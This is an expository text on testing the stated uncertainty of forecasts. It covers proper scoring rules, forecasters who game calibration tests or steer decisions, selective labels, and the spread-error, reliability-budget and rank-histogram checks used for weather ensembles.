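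Risk managers face a related problem with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Expected shortfall is not elicitable alone, but Fissler and Ziegel proved that, under mild conditions, it is elicitable together with value at risk, the quantile where those cases begin.

Scoring a model's report of its own ignorance is less promising. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) studied models that output a distribution over probabilities, whose width can represent ignorance. Training them to minimise a loss favoured reports with more or less confidence than the data warranted. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended this result in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* and concluded that no loss seems to reward such models for representing their ignorance faithfully. A score therefore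 probably cannot show an auditor whether a model has correctly divided its total uncertainty between chance and ignorance.

### A small penalty and a large stake

Even a proper scoring rule gives little protection when the forecaster cares about the decision. One such rule, the logarithmic score, charges the forecaster minus the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. If a normal forecast has the right mean but its standard deviation is *r* times the true one, the expected extra penalty is

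ln *r* + 1/(2*r*²) - 1/2.

This is about 0.009 for an overstatement of 10 percent, but the safety stock grows by the full 10 percent, from 38 units to 42 at depot B.

Suppose the depot manager produces the forecast. The company charges the manager £100 per point of logarithmic score and deducts £100 from the manager's bonus whenever the depot runs out. Overstating the standard deviation by 10 percent adds 85 pence to the expected score penalty. It also cuts the probability of running out from 10 percent to 7.9 percent, which saves the manager £2.07 on average. The manager gains most by overstating the standard deviation by about 12 percent.

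Raising the charge for a bad score reduces the distortion without removing it. At £1,000 per point, the best overstatement is still about 1 percent. For small overstatements, the score penalty grows with the square of the overstatement, while the gain from fewer shortages grows in proportion to it, so a small enough overstatement always brings a net gain.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that account for what the expert gains from the decision. For the depot, such a rule would offset the manager's benefit from a larger order. The company would have to know how much that benefit was worth, which the manager has reasons to conceal.

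An outside auditor could look for the overstatement in past outcomes instead. With a 10 percent overstatement, the squared errors divided by the reported variance average 0.83 instead of 1. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the overstatement. For *n* independent outcomes with normal errors, the logarithm of the average has a standard error of roughly √(2/*n*), so the auditor needs

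*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.21)² ≈ 430.

At one forecast a week, that is more than eight years of records from one depot. A 50 percent overstatement would take fewer than 30 weeks to detect, so a short record can be enough to detect a large error but not a modest one.

The auditor needs more outcomes if the test only counts how often demand stays below the 0.9 quantile, because the count ignores how far each outcome falls from the quantile. An overstatement of 10 percent raises that coverage from 90 percent to 92.1 percent, and detecting the difference takes about 1,550 outcomes. Correlated errors also raise the number needed, from 430 to about 550 if each week's error carries over 35 percent of the previous one.

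A company with hundreds of depots can collect 430 outcomes within weeks, but a heatwave that affects them all would make those outcomes far from independent. Pooling the outcomes also brings back the risk that errors cancel. To detect a 10 percent overstatement in each of ten product groups, the auditor needs about 430 outcomes per group, or 4,300 in total. Ten separate tests at the 5 percent level would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering that chance to about 5 percent requires about 730 outcomes per group.

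### Steering with calibrated statements

A forecaster can choose how much to reveal while keeping every statement calibrated, and more data would not expose this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example, which involves a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses which investigation to run, but must report its result honestly.

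The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 out of 100 defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The report "50 percent likely to be guilty" is exactly right for the 60 flagged defendants, and "certainly innocent" is right for the other 40. The judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. She reaches the correct verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without any evidence.

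A forecaster can do the same with a reported standard deviation. Suppose a software vendor can tell from early orders whether next week's demand at a depot will have a standard deviation of 10 or 30. Each happens half the time, and the mean is always 100. The company sends an order to a planner for review whenever the reported standard deviation exceeds 25. Truthful forecasts would send half the orders to the planner. If the vendor instead reports the combined distribution every week, like the uninformed forecaster described earlier, the reported standard deviation is always 22.4 and the planner reviews no orders.

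These forecasts are calibrated. Demand stays below the reported 0.9 quantile in 90 percent of all weeks, but the rate is 99.5 percent in quiet weeks and only 80.5 percent in volatile ones. An auditor could find this problem by using the early orders to separate the two kinds of week, but not from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or hide the result. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, replace that assumption with a penalty for miscalibration. They model an online platform that forecasts a product's quality for a customer who can't see its algorithm. If miscalibration hurts the platform enough, for example through lost reputation, the platform can do as well as if it had publicly committed to an algorithm in advance. A stiff penalty therefore makes the platform more believable, but also lets it profit from withholding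 detail.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) models a forecaster who repeatedly faces a calibration test. The user trusts the forecasts while they match past frequencies and punishes the forecaster when they don't. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can earn the same long-run average as the prosecutor-style sender. In one example, a financial platform knows each day whether the chance of a rising market is 5 percent or 95 percent, and both are equally common. Precise forecasts help its reputation, but uncertain users spend longer on the site. For some values of those two benefits, the platform does best by announcing 15 percent and 85 percent. When the truth is 5 percent, it announces 15 percent eight times out of nine and 85 percent otherwise, and it does the reverse when the truth is 95 percent. Each announcement then matches how often the market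 rises after it, so the platform passes the test.

The same platform would fail a calibration check if it announced 0 and 100 percent. A calibrated forecaster can claim less knowledge than it has, but not more. If it discards information, its reported variance can be too small in particular weeks, such as the vendor's volatile ones, but never too small on average.

Real tests also allow some error, which a forecaster can exploit. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, derive the best way to do so when the forecaster's benefit depends only on the forecast and the user's response. The forecaster overstates high probabilities, understates low ones, and reports those in the middle accurately. An auditor who tolerates a small average error should therefore check whether it is concentrated at the extremes, where it may change the most decisions.

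### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the subject. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and stay dry otherwise, so the forecasts are always badly wrong. Choosing forecasts partly at random prevents this, because nature must then choose the weather without knowing the exact forecast, and the forecaster can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather.

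One way to do this without using any meteorology is to keep a record of past forecasts and look for two neighbouring percentages, where it has rained more often than forecast at one and less often at the other. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random, with odds chosen so that neither error can keep growing.

Adding more calibration tests doesn't solve the problem. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* proves that a forecaster who knows a list of such tests in advance can pass them all, even if the list is infinite. Comparing forecasters works better, because an informed forecaster can expose an uninformed one when their predictions disagree. The auditor can compare them with a proper scoring rule, under which the vendor who concealed the volatile weeks would score worse than a rival who reported them. Without a rival who has the same information, the auditor has nothing to compare the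 vendor's score with.

Forecasters can score better on some calibration measures by withholding information. Suppose 100 products have different probabilities of selling out, all between one-third and two-thirds. A popular measure, expected calibration error, groups identical forecasts and compares each group's forecast with how often the event happened. An honest forecaster states a different probability for each product, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and is off by at least 33 percentage points. If the average probability is 50 percent, a forecaster who states 50 percent for every product has an error of only about 4 points.

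Recent work offers replacements. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs a measure for a fixed batch of yes-or-no forecasts under which honest reporting always gets the best expected score. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports that this guarantee fails when such a measure is applied to the confidence scores of a classifier with many possible answers, and it supplies a corrected version. For forecasts issued one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) gives measures under which a forecaster can gain only a little by misreporting.

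These theorems show what a forecaster could do under stated assumptions. Jain and Perchet's forecaster knows the true process, has a clear interest in the decision and is punished heavily for failing. Foster and Vohra's forecaster aims only to pass the test. An ordinary demand model fits neither description, since its developers usually train it to reduce forecast error. But a developer who repeatedly picks the version with the lowest calibration error could unintentionally end up with needlessly coarse forecasts.

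Feng and Tang suggest that their result may explain why neural networks are often overconfident at both ends of the scale, if the training loss plays the role of the forecaster's interest. This is a conjecture, since overfitting could produce the same pattern.

The little evidence there is from practice points to a simpler failure. The property site Redfin labels a house a "hot home" if it has at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 hot homes listed in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, and found that 53.1 percent had accepted an offer in that time. The forecasts therefore failed an ordinary calibration test, and no theory of subtle persuasion is needed to explain them. The check covered only one county and one fortnight, and it can't show whether the cause was a commercial interest or an outdated model.

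### Testing forecasts through the decisions they feed

An auditor who knows which decisions a forecast will inform can test it for those decisions alone, without checking that every stated probability is right. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls a forecast *decision-calibrated* if users can calculate from it, correctly on average, the loss that their decisions will bring. The definition covers a chosen set of loss functions and their corresponding decision rules. In the earlier example, where depot B's true standard deviation was 20 and the model reported 10, the forecast fails this test because the company calculated an expected cost of £18 but faced one of £44.

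Decision calibration guarantees that the average loss a user calculates is right and that no other decision rule in the set would do better for that user. Zhao and colleagues note that the first guarantee matters most when outcomes arrive late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up all its patients. Both guarantees apply to averages, not to any individual patient.

The narrower test also needs much less data. When a model forecasts probabilities for many skin diseases, the number of cases needed to check every combination of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of diseases. The narrower test's data requirement grows far more slowly if each clinic chooses among a limited number of treatments. Zhao and colleagues adjusted neural networks to pass the narrower test on skin-lesion and everyday images, and the adjusted forecasts led to better decisions than forecasts from existing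 methods did.

Their analysis also shows that a user can safely choose between accepting a model's top answer and abstaining at a fixed penalty if the confidence score is calibrated, meaning that the top answer is right as often as the score indicates. The score isn't enough for a doctor who must weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy, because that decision also depends on the probabilities of the other answers.

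*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit to this approach. No measure can both cap the avoidable loss of every user who takes the forecasts at face value and approach zero on a large sample of perfectly calibrated forecasts. If every forecast in the sample is a different number, someone looking back can match each one to its own outcome, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts appear to leave room for improvement.

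One solution is for users to round each probability before acting on it, so that many forecasts share a value and the auditor can compare that value with how often the event occurred. With an older measure based on rounding, halving the measurement error requires eight times as many outcomes. The new measure's error shrinks at close to the best possible rate as outcomes accumulate.

None of this prevents a forecaster from steering users. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025), a forecaster picks from the available decision-calibrated forecasts the one that leads users to the actions it prefers. Users can safely follow that forecast, but a forecaster with different interests could have told them more.

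An auditor must also test the forecasts that reach the decision. Some AI systems generate several answers and return the one with the highest confidence score, which favours answers whose scores are too high by luck. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) tested this with 16 candidate answers and a target error rate of 5 percent. In 44 of 67 combinations of models, confidence thresholds that met the target for individual answers missed it for the selected answers. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. Recalibrating on the selected answers reduced the gap without retraining the models.

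### Outcomes that the decision prevents

All these tests assume that the outcome eventually appears in the records. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this as the problem of *selective labels*. An evaluation on the available records measures the forecast's error only for people who were approved or released.

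Missing outcomes can make a good forecast look bad. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated medical model and hid some of the outcomes. The model seemed to overstate risk when the remaining records contained too many patients without the condition, and to understate it when they contained too many with it. Giving more weight to the remaining patients who resembled the missing ones recovered the correct result.

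Weighting works only if the records contain whatever influenced the earlier decisions. A loan officer may have refused people after a conversation that nobody wrote down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) handles such cases by calculating a range. Suppose a bank accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and 70 of them default. The default rate for all 1,000 could be from 7 percent, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 37 percent, if all would have. If the bank can justify assuming that refused applicants would default between one and three times as often as accepted ones, the range narrows to 10 to 16 percent.

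Selective labels are especially a problem for reported variances because many rules avoid uncertain options. If a lender refuses everyone whose forecast is wide, it will record outcomes only for narrow forecasts. When a forecast is narrower than it should be, the lender accepts the applicant and eventually sees evidence of the mistake. But if the forecast is too wide, the lender refuses the applicant and never sees the outcome, so the error can persist indefinitely. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) models a similar loop, in which a person's actions affect which outcomes enter the data used for later decisions, and shows that it settles into a steady state. The lender could break the loop by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though this would mean making some bad loans.

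### Forecasts that change the outcome

Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, which can make a warning look right or wrong whatever the quality of the forecast. If a lender charges more interest because a borrower's forecast is uncertain, the higher payments may cause a default, and the warning then looks right. If a satellite operator moves a spacecraft after a warning, the collision doesn't happen and the warning looks like a false alarm, though the records can't show whether the spacecraft would otherwise have been hit.

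A user can't tell from calibration on past data what will happen after a change in policy. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example with two possible worlds, which can be pictured as two hospitals. In the first, patients have received on average one unit more than a standard dose, and each extra unit raises their health score by one point. In the second, they have received one unit less, and each extra unit lowers the score by one point. Past treatment has raised the average score by one point in both hospitals, so the records of patients' characteristics and results look identical. The same forecast is perfectly calibrated in both, but a doctor who responds to it by raising the dose helps patients in the first hospital and harms them in the second.

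Lending has both gaps because a new scoring model changes who applies and how they behave, and the lender then sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes this sequence and treats learning from accepted applicants alone as the naive approach. Weather forecasts are easier to check. A grower's heaters may save the blossom, but they don't change the temperature at the nearest weather station, so anyone can still compare it with the forecast.

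## How weather forecasters test spread against skill

Weather services can check a reported variance more easily than most organisations, because they observe outcomes within days at thousands of places. The usual check compares the average *spread* of an ensemble, which is the standard deviation of its members around their mean, with the average *skill* of that mean, measured by its error. The check is good at finding large faults, but because it compares only averages, a forecaster can pass it while reporting the wrong variance every day.

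### The spread-error equation

Suppose an ensemble of *n* members forecasts tomorrow's temperature at a weather station. In a perfect ensemble, the members and the true temperature are independent draws from the same distribution, which has variance σ². The average squared distance from the centre of that distribution is σ² for the true temperature and σ²/*n* for the ensemble mean, which averages *n* draws. The two deviations are independent, so the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is σ² + σ²/*n*, or σ²(*n* + 1)/*n*.

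Nobody knows σ², but the variance of the members, calculated by dividing by *n* - 1, estimates it correctly on average. Over many forecasts, this gives the spread-error equation:

mean squared error of the ensemble mean = (*n* + 1)/*n* × average ensemble variance.

With ten members and an average variance of 4 square degrees, the mean squared error should be 4.4, which is the variance multiplied by (*n* + 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of members. Leaving out this factor would make a perfect ten-member ensemble look about 10 percent too narrow. Leutbecher derives the equation this way in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* and advises forecasters to correct for ensemble size when they have 20 members or fewer. Some software calculates the variance by dividing by *n* instead of *n* - 1, and the factor then becomes (*n* + 1)/(*n* - 1).

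The equation also holds under a weaker assumption than independence. In *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, Dirkson and Buehner (2025) explain that the truth need only be *exchangeable* with the members, meaning that swapping it with any of them would leave the joint distribution of all the values unchanged. Both work at Environment and Climate Change Canada, which runs the country's weather service.

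Forecasters often divide the corrected average variance by the mean squared error and take the square root, which gives the *spread-skill ratio*. They usually take a ratio below 1 to mean that the ensemble is too narrow, and one above 1 to mean that it is too wide. Developers of AI weather models have adopted the ratio, and *Sonny-ENS* (2026) presents it as a measure of calibration. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) states only that exchangeability implies an expected ratio of 1. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) reasons in the other direction, taking a ratio of 1 to indicate "perfect dispersion", but a ratio of 1 does not imply this.

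### Allowing for bias and measurement error

An ensemble can fail the test even if its variance is right. A forecast that is always 1 degree too warm has an extra square degree of error, and so does one that a forecaster checks against a thermometer with an error variance of 1. Rodwell, Lang and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability in ensemble data assimilation*, separate these contributions with a *reliability budget*:

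mean squared departure from observations = bias² + ensemble variance + observation-error variance + residual.

Suppose the mean squared departure is 6 square degrees, the ensemble variance (already corrected for ensemble size) is 3.5, the bias is 1 degree and the thermometer's error variance is 0.5. The residual is then 6 - 1 - 3.5 - 0.5 = 1. A forecaster who compared only 6 with 3.5 would add 2.5 to the variance, although 1.5 of that gap comes from the squared bias and the thermometer's error. Rodwell (2016), in *Using ensemble data assimilation to diagnose flow-dependent forecast reliability*, warns that neglecting bias can lead forecasters to inflate the variance in this way.

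Rodwell applied the budget to 54 cases in which a trough of low pressure lay over the Rockies with warm, unstable air ahead of it, a pattern that often produces large thunderstorms. He compared forecasts of high-altitude wind, about 12 hours ahead, with measurements from aircraft. Around the Great Lakes, the residual was roughly twice the ensemble variance. If all of it came from missing variance, the ensemble had only about a third of the variance it should have had. Rodwell thought measurement error was an unlikely explanation because aircraft wind measurements are accurate and plentiful there. But he could not tell whether the model represented its own uncertainty too weakly or put the storms' heating too low in the atmosphere.

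To test the ensemble's variance, the budget relies on another reported variance, the error variance that forecasters assign to their instruments. Rodwell and colleagues found that the residual was sensitive to this assigned variance, and they also used the budget to adjust it. A developer can reasonably do this, but an outside auditor would want independent evidence of the instruments' accuracy, since a larger assumed error makes the same ensemble look wider. Rodwell and Wernli (2023), in *Uncertainty growth and forecast reliability during extratropical cyclogenesis*, point out that weather centres sometimes inflate the assigned errors for technical reasons, which can leave a large residual even when the forecasts are reliable. Eliashiv, Subramanian and Miller (2020), in *A Reliability Budget analysis of CESM-DART*, found that the residual was often the largest term in the budget for an experimental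 ocean-atmosphere system.

Forecasters can instead compare forecasts with an *analysis*, the weather centre's best reconstruction of the atmosphere from all its observations. But Leutbecher notes that for forecasts a day or two ahead, an analysis from the same system may share the forecast's errors, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

Removing the bias can also distort the measured error. If a forecaster estimates the average error from five years of past forecasts and subtracts it from those same forecasts, the remaining squared error is on average a fifth too small, because the correction partly fits chance errors. If the forecaster instead corrects each year using the other four, the squared error is on average a quarter too large. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, derive factors that remove both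 distortions. They report that without these factors, spread-error ratios from five years of forecasts can vary by 12 percent in either direction, depending on the method.

### Three forecasters who pass

Suppose the weather is settled on half the days, when forecast errors have a variance of 1, and unsettled on the other half, when they have a variance of 9. Each day, three forecasters issue the same unbiased central forecast, using ensembles large enough that the correction for ensemble size is negligible. The first reports the true variance, the second reports 5 every day, and the third reports 9 on settled days and 1 on unsettled days.

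| Forecaster | Reported on settled days | Reported on unsettled days | Average reported variance | Mean squared error | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1.05 |
| Constant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.30 |
| Reversed | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.83 |

All three pass the spread-error test exactly. The logarithmic score, for which lower is better, ranks them correctly. For normal forecasts, its expected value on a given day is, up to a constant, ½[ln(reported variance) + true variance/reported variance]. The reversed forecaster scores badly mainly because of the unsettled days, when the true variance is nine times the reported variance.

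For the fruit grower in the earlier example, a forecast minimum of 2°C means a 2.3 percent probability of frost on a settled night and 25 percent on an unsettled one. Heating costs £100 a night and saves £1,000 of blossom if there is frost. With the truthful forecaster, the grower heats only on unsettled nights, at an average cost of £61 a night including frost losses. The constant forecaster gives a probability of 19 percent every time, so the grower heats every night for £100. With the reversed forecaster, the grower heats only on settled nights, at an average cost of £176. Never heating would cost an average of £138, so the reversed forecasts are worse than none, even though their average variance is exactly right.

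### Sorting the days by spread

To expose the reversed widths, a forecaster can group days with similar reported variances and repeat the spread-error test in each group. On a plot of error against spread, the truthful forecaster has two points on the diagonal, where spread and error are equal, while the reversed forecaster has one point far above it and one far below. The constant forecaster reports the same variance every day, and so has a single point on the diagonal and also passes this test. Only a comparison with a better-informed forecaster, such as by log score, shows how much the constant forecasts leave out.

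Leutbecher sorts forecasts from many places and dates by spread, divides them into 20 groups of equal size, and compares spread with error in each. In one-day-ahead forecasts for the winter of 2008-09, three of the four leading ensembles he examined had too much variance where their spread was large and too little where it was small. The fourth, from Canada, had the most reliable spread but the least accurate mean, so it was not the best forecast overall.

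Sorting days by weather pattern, rather than by spread, can also be useful. In *Flow-Dependent Reliability*, Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2018) found that the European Centre's ensemble largely satisfied the average test up to ten days ahead, but that its jet-stream spread was too small after the Rockies pattern. This pattern is a fair basis for grouping days because forecasters can identify it when they issue the forecast. Grouping days by how bad the eventual storm was would be unfair, because even a perfect ensemble would look too narrow on days chosen for their surprising outcomes.

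Small ensembles complicate the binned test. The variance of ten members is a noisy estimate, so some days are in the low-spread group only because the members happened to fall close together. The errors on those days will be larger than the spread suggests, and the opposite happens in the high-spread group. In the three-forecaster example, a line fitted to the truthful forecaster's squared errors against its reported variances would have a slope of 1 with an unlimited number of members, about 0.9 with 50, and 0.64 with ten.

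Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026), in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, use this slope to test whether changes in spread carry real information two to six weeks ahead. They find that the slope depends on sampling error, on how much the true uncertainty varies, and on how well the model represents that variation. An auditor can't tell from a low slope alone which of these is responsible. Averaging over time reduces the sampling error, and in their forecasts it made ten-member ensembles about as reliable in this respect as larger ones.

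### Why one day's error says little about its spread

The correlation between each day's spread and that day's error is weak even for the truthful forecaster, because a wide distribution makes a large error more likely but doesn't guarantee one. On unsettled days, the error is still smaller than 1 degree about a quarter of the time. If someone picks one settled and one unsettled day at random, the settled day has the larger error about one time in five.

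The truthful forecaster's reported variance and squared error have a correlation of only 0.40. If the true variance alternated between 4 and 6 instead, the correlation would fall to 0.14, even though the average variance would still be 5 and the forecaster would still report each variance correctly. For normally distributed errors, the correlation can never exceed 0.58, however much the variance changes from day to day. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) conclude in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that spread is most useful for predicting error when it is unusually large or small.

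The result also depends on the units. The truthful forecaster's correlation is 0.51 instead of 0.40 when it is calculated from the standard deviation and the absolute error. *Assessing the Ensemble Spread-Error Relationship* (Hopson, 2014) makes this criticism and a more serious one, that the correlation depends on both the quality of the ensemble and the stability of the weather. A forecaster in a changeable climate could therefore get a higher correlation than an equally good one in a steady climate.

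Van Schaeybroeck (2015), in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*, suggests treating the forecast of the error as a probability distribution. He takes the logarithms of spread and error before fitting a line. This makes the scatter of the errors similar at every level of spread, so the days with the widest forecasts no longer dominate the result.

### Ranks, frequencies and scores

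The *rank histogram* tests more than the variance. Each day, the forecaster sorts the ensemble members and records where the true value falls among them. Ten members create eleven slots, including one below the lowest member and one above the highest, and the true value should land in each about 9 percent of the time. If it lands in the outer slots too often, the histogram is U-shaped, and forecasters usually conclude that the ensemble is too narrow. A hump in the middle suggests that the ensemble is too wide, and a slope suggests bias.

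For the reversed forecaster, the outcome would fall in the outermost tenth of the forecast distribution on 29 percent of days. The constant forecaster's histogram would also be uneven, with 63 percent of outcomes in the middle half. But different faults can cancel out, as in a 2001 example by Hamill, described by Dirkson and Buehner, in which forecasts that were too warm, too cold and too wide at different times together produced a flat histogram. The histogram also records only each outcome's rank, so an outcome just above the highest member counts the same as one 10 degrees above it.

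A *reliability diagram* checks probabilities for a chosen event, such as a temperature above 30°C. The forecaster groups the days that had the same forecast probability, say 20 percent, and plots how often the event happened. Decision-makers who act at a probability threshold, like the grower, can see whether the probabilities near their own threshold are right. But each diagram covers only one event, and small ensembles look overconfident even when their members are consistent with the truth. In short-range forecasts, such as two days ahead, the ensemble is also so narrow compared with the usual range of weather that most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the diagram barely changes with the ensemble's width. Leutbecher avoids this short-range problem by defining the event relative to the forecast, for example as wind that exceeds the ensemble mean by at least one typical error.

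The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, covers all thresholds at once. For each possible temperature, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will fall below that temperature, subtracts 1 if it did or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The score is the total of these squares over all temperatures. It is in degrees, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. Lower scores are better. Because the CRPS is a proper scoring rule, the truthful forecaster gets the lowest average score, 1.13, against 1.21 for the constant forecaster and 1.39 for the reversed one.

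The CRPS is much less sensitive to width than the log score is, and the two can disagree about which of two wrong widths is worse. Leutbecher derives the expected CRPS for a normal forecast with the right mean, true standard deviation σₜ and reported standard deviation σ_f:

expected CRPS = [√(2σₜ² + 2σ_f²) - σ_f] / √π.

Reporting half the true standard deviation raises the CRPS by 8 percent, while reporting double raises it by 16 percent. The log score rises by 0.81 for half and 0.32 for double. A developer choosing between those two versions of a model would pick the narrow one by CRPS and the wide one by log score. At depot B, where the true standard deviation is 20 units, the company's expected cost is £44 if the model reports 10 and about £52 if it reports 40, so a developer using the log score would pick the more expensive version.

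An ensemble with an accurate mean can also score well on the CRPS despite reporting the wrong spread. The CRPS is proportional to the size of the errors, so an ensemble whose errors are 8 percent smaller than a rival's could report half the correct standard deviation and still score slightly better than the rival, even if the rival's standard deviation is correct. An auditor checking the variance therefore can't rely on CRPS rankings.

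Forecasters usually run all these checks on one place and one quantity at a time. Suppose temperature forecasts for 100 towns each have a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The average over all the towns has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees if the errors are independent, and 3 degrees if every town has the same error. The checks at individual towns would give the same results in both cases. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) reports that ensembles made by slightly altering AI weather models had well-calibrated spread at individual grid points, but up to about three times too much spread in the average over the whole area, because each member had nearly the same offset everywhere.

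### How equal spread and error can mislead

Dirkson and Buehner prove that the spread-error equation can hold when the ensemble's variance is wrong, even if the forecasts have no average bias. Their proof uses the *climatological variance*, which is how much a value varies from day to day over the whole test period. Call this variance *V*ₓ for an ensemble member and *V*ᵧ for the truth. Call the covariance between two members, which measures how far they rise and fall together, *C*ₓₓ, and the covariance between a member and the truth *C*ₓᵧ. The average bias is *b*. Then:

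- The expected ensemble variance is *V*ₓ - *C*ₓₓ.
- The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is (*V*ₓ - *C*ₓₓ)/*n* + *V*ᵧ + *C*ₓₓ - 2*C*ₓᵧ + *b*².

Multiplying the variance by (*n* + 1)/*n* and subtracting the squared error gives

(*V*ₓ - *V*ᵧ) - 2(*C*ₓₓ - *C*ₓᵧ) - *b*².

A reliable ensemble satisfies the equation because all three terms are zero, but an unreliable one can also satisfy it if the terms cancel. The reliability budget removes *b*², but the other two terms still cancel whenever the error in the climatological variance is twice the error in the covariance.

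The researchers simulated this with 100,000 forecasts of 50 members each. In one experiment, the members had a bias of -0.3 and a climatological variance of 1.09, compared with 1 for the truth. The squared bias of 0.09 cancelled the excess variance, so the average test did not detect a problem. This could happen in practice if someone widened an ensemble to cover its bias. The reliability budget and the rank histogram both revealed the problem.

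Neither did so in the second experiment, where the members had no average bias but a climatological variance of 4. For example, the real temperature might vary around normal with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, while the forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 6. The ensemble's spread and root-mean-square error are both 2.5 degrees. Yet when the ensemble mean is 6 degrees above normal, the true temperature averages only 3.3 above. When the ensemble mean is normal, the true temperature is usually within about half a degree of it, so the stated spread is several times too large. The forecasts exaggerate every departure from normal, but a test that compares only averages can't distinguish that exaggeration from random error.

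In the third experiment, the members varied too little, with a climatological variance of 0.6, so the truth was usually among the most extreme members when the forecast was far from normal. Spread still matched error and the rank histogram was still flat, but a reliability diagram showed that the forecasts greatly underestimated the chance of extreme values.

The histogram was flat because a rank depends only on the differences between the truth and the members. When all the values are jointly normal, the typical sizes of those differences depend on the same two quantities that the spread-error test compares. The reversed forecaster's histogram was uneven because the variance in that example changes from day to day, so the values aren't jointly normal. Dirkson and Buehner repeated the simulation over a wide range of settings and found the same blind spot throughout, including in the part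 of the CRPS that should measure reliability. Reliability diagrams detected the problem for high and extreme thresholds. For the median, they depended only on the correlations, so a forecaster who checked only "above or below normal" could miss a large error in the climatological variance.

They also found the pattern in Canada's operational ensemble. They examined two summer months of forecasts, made five days ahead, of the temperature a little under a kilometre above the ground. In part of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied too much from day to day, but the covariance error balanced this and the reliability budget was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true temperature often fell among the members closest to normal, and the ensemble overstated the chance of the hottest 5 percent of temperatures even after the researchers removed its average bias. This shows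 that an operational ensemble can pass the reliability budget check despite such errors, but one region in one summer can't show how common the problem is. The researchers also treated the weather centre's own analysis as the truth.

### Tuning to the test

Forecasters use the spread-error test to adjust their systems as well as to grade them, so a misleading result can make the forecasts worse. Dirkson and Buehner examine an ensemble whose members vary twice as much as the truth. The members have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and with the truth. With the same temperatures as before, the ensemble's spread is 1.9 degrees and its error is 3.0, so most forecasters would call it too narrow.

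They might then add random noise to each member until the spread reached 3.0 degrees. The ensemble would pass the test and have a flat rank histogram, but its error would still be 3.0 degrees. The right correction is to halve every member's departure from normal. This reduces both the error and the spread to 0.95 degrees, so the ensemble passes with less than a third of the noisy version's spread. The grower using the noisy version would pay for heating on many nights when the corrected one could have ruled out frost.

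The researchers calculated the right correction for a range of simulated ensembles. Ensembles with more spread than error needed less spread, but those with less spread than error, called "underdispersive", sometimes needed more and sometimes needed less. That label therefore reliably indicates the correction only in some cases, such as when the forecasts have the right climatological variance.

Dirkson and Buehner propose three statistics in place of the single comparison, calculated separately for each location and forecast range:

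1. The mean bias is the average forecast minus the average observation.
2. The climatological variance bias is the members' variance over time minus that of the observations, after subtracting observation error from the latter.
3. The predictability bias is the correlation between members minus the correlation between a member and the truth, again allowing for observation error.

For the exaggerated forecasts in the second experiment, the mean bias is 0, the variance bias is 3 and the predictability bias is about -0.07. A developer would see from these figures that the members vary too much. Adding noise would make both the variance bias and the predictability bias worse.

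For jointly normal values, these statistics fully describe reliability. But they are averages over all days, so they can't detect an ensemble that assigns the right variances to the wrong days. The reversed forecaster would pass all three checks, because it has no mean bias, the right total variance and the right covariances. The binned test has the opposite weakness: it can't detect the exaggerated forecasts by sorting days by spread, because their expected spread is the same every day.

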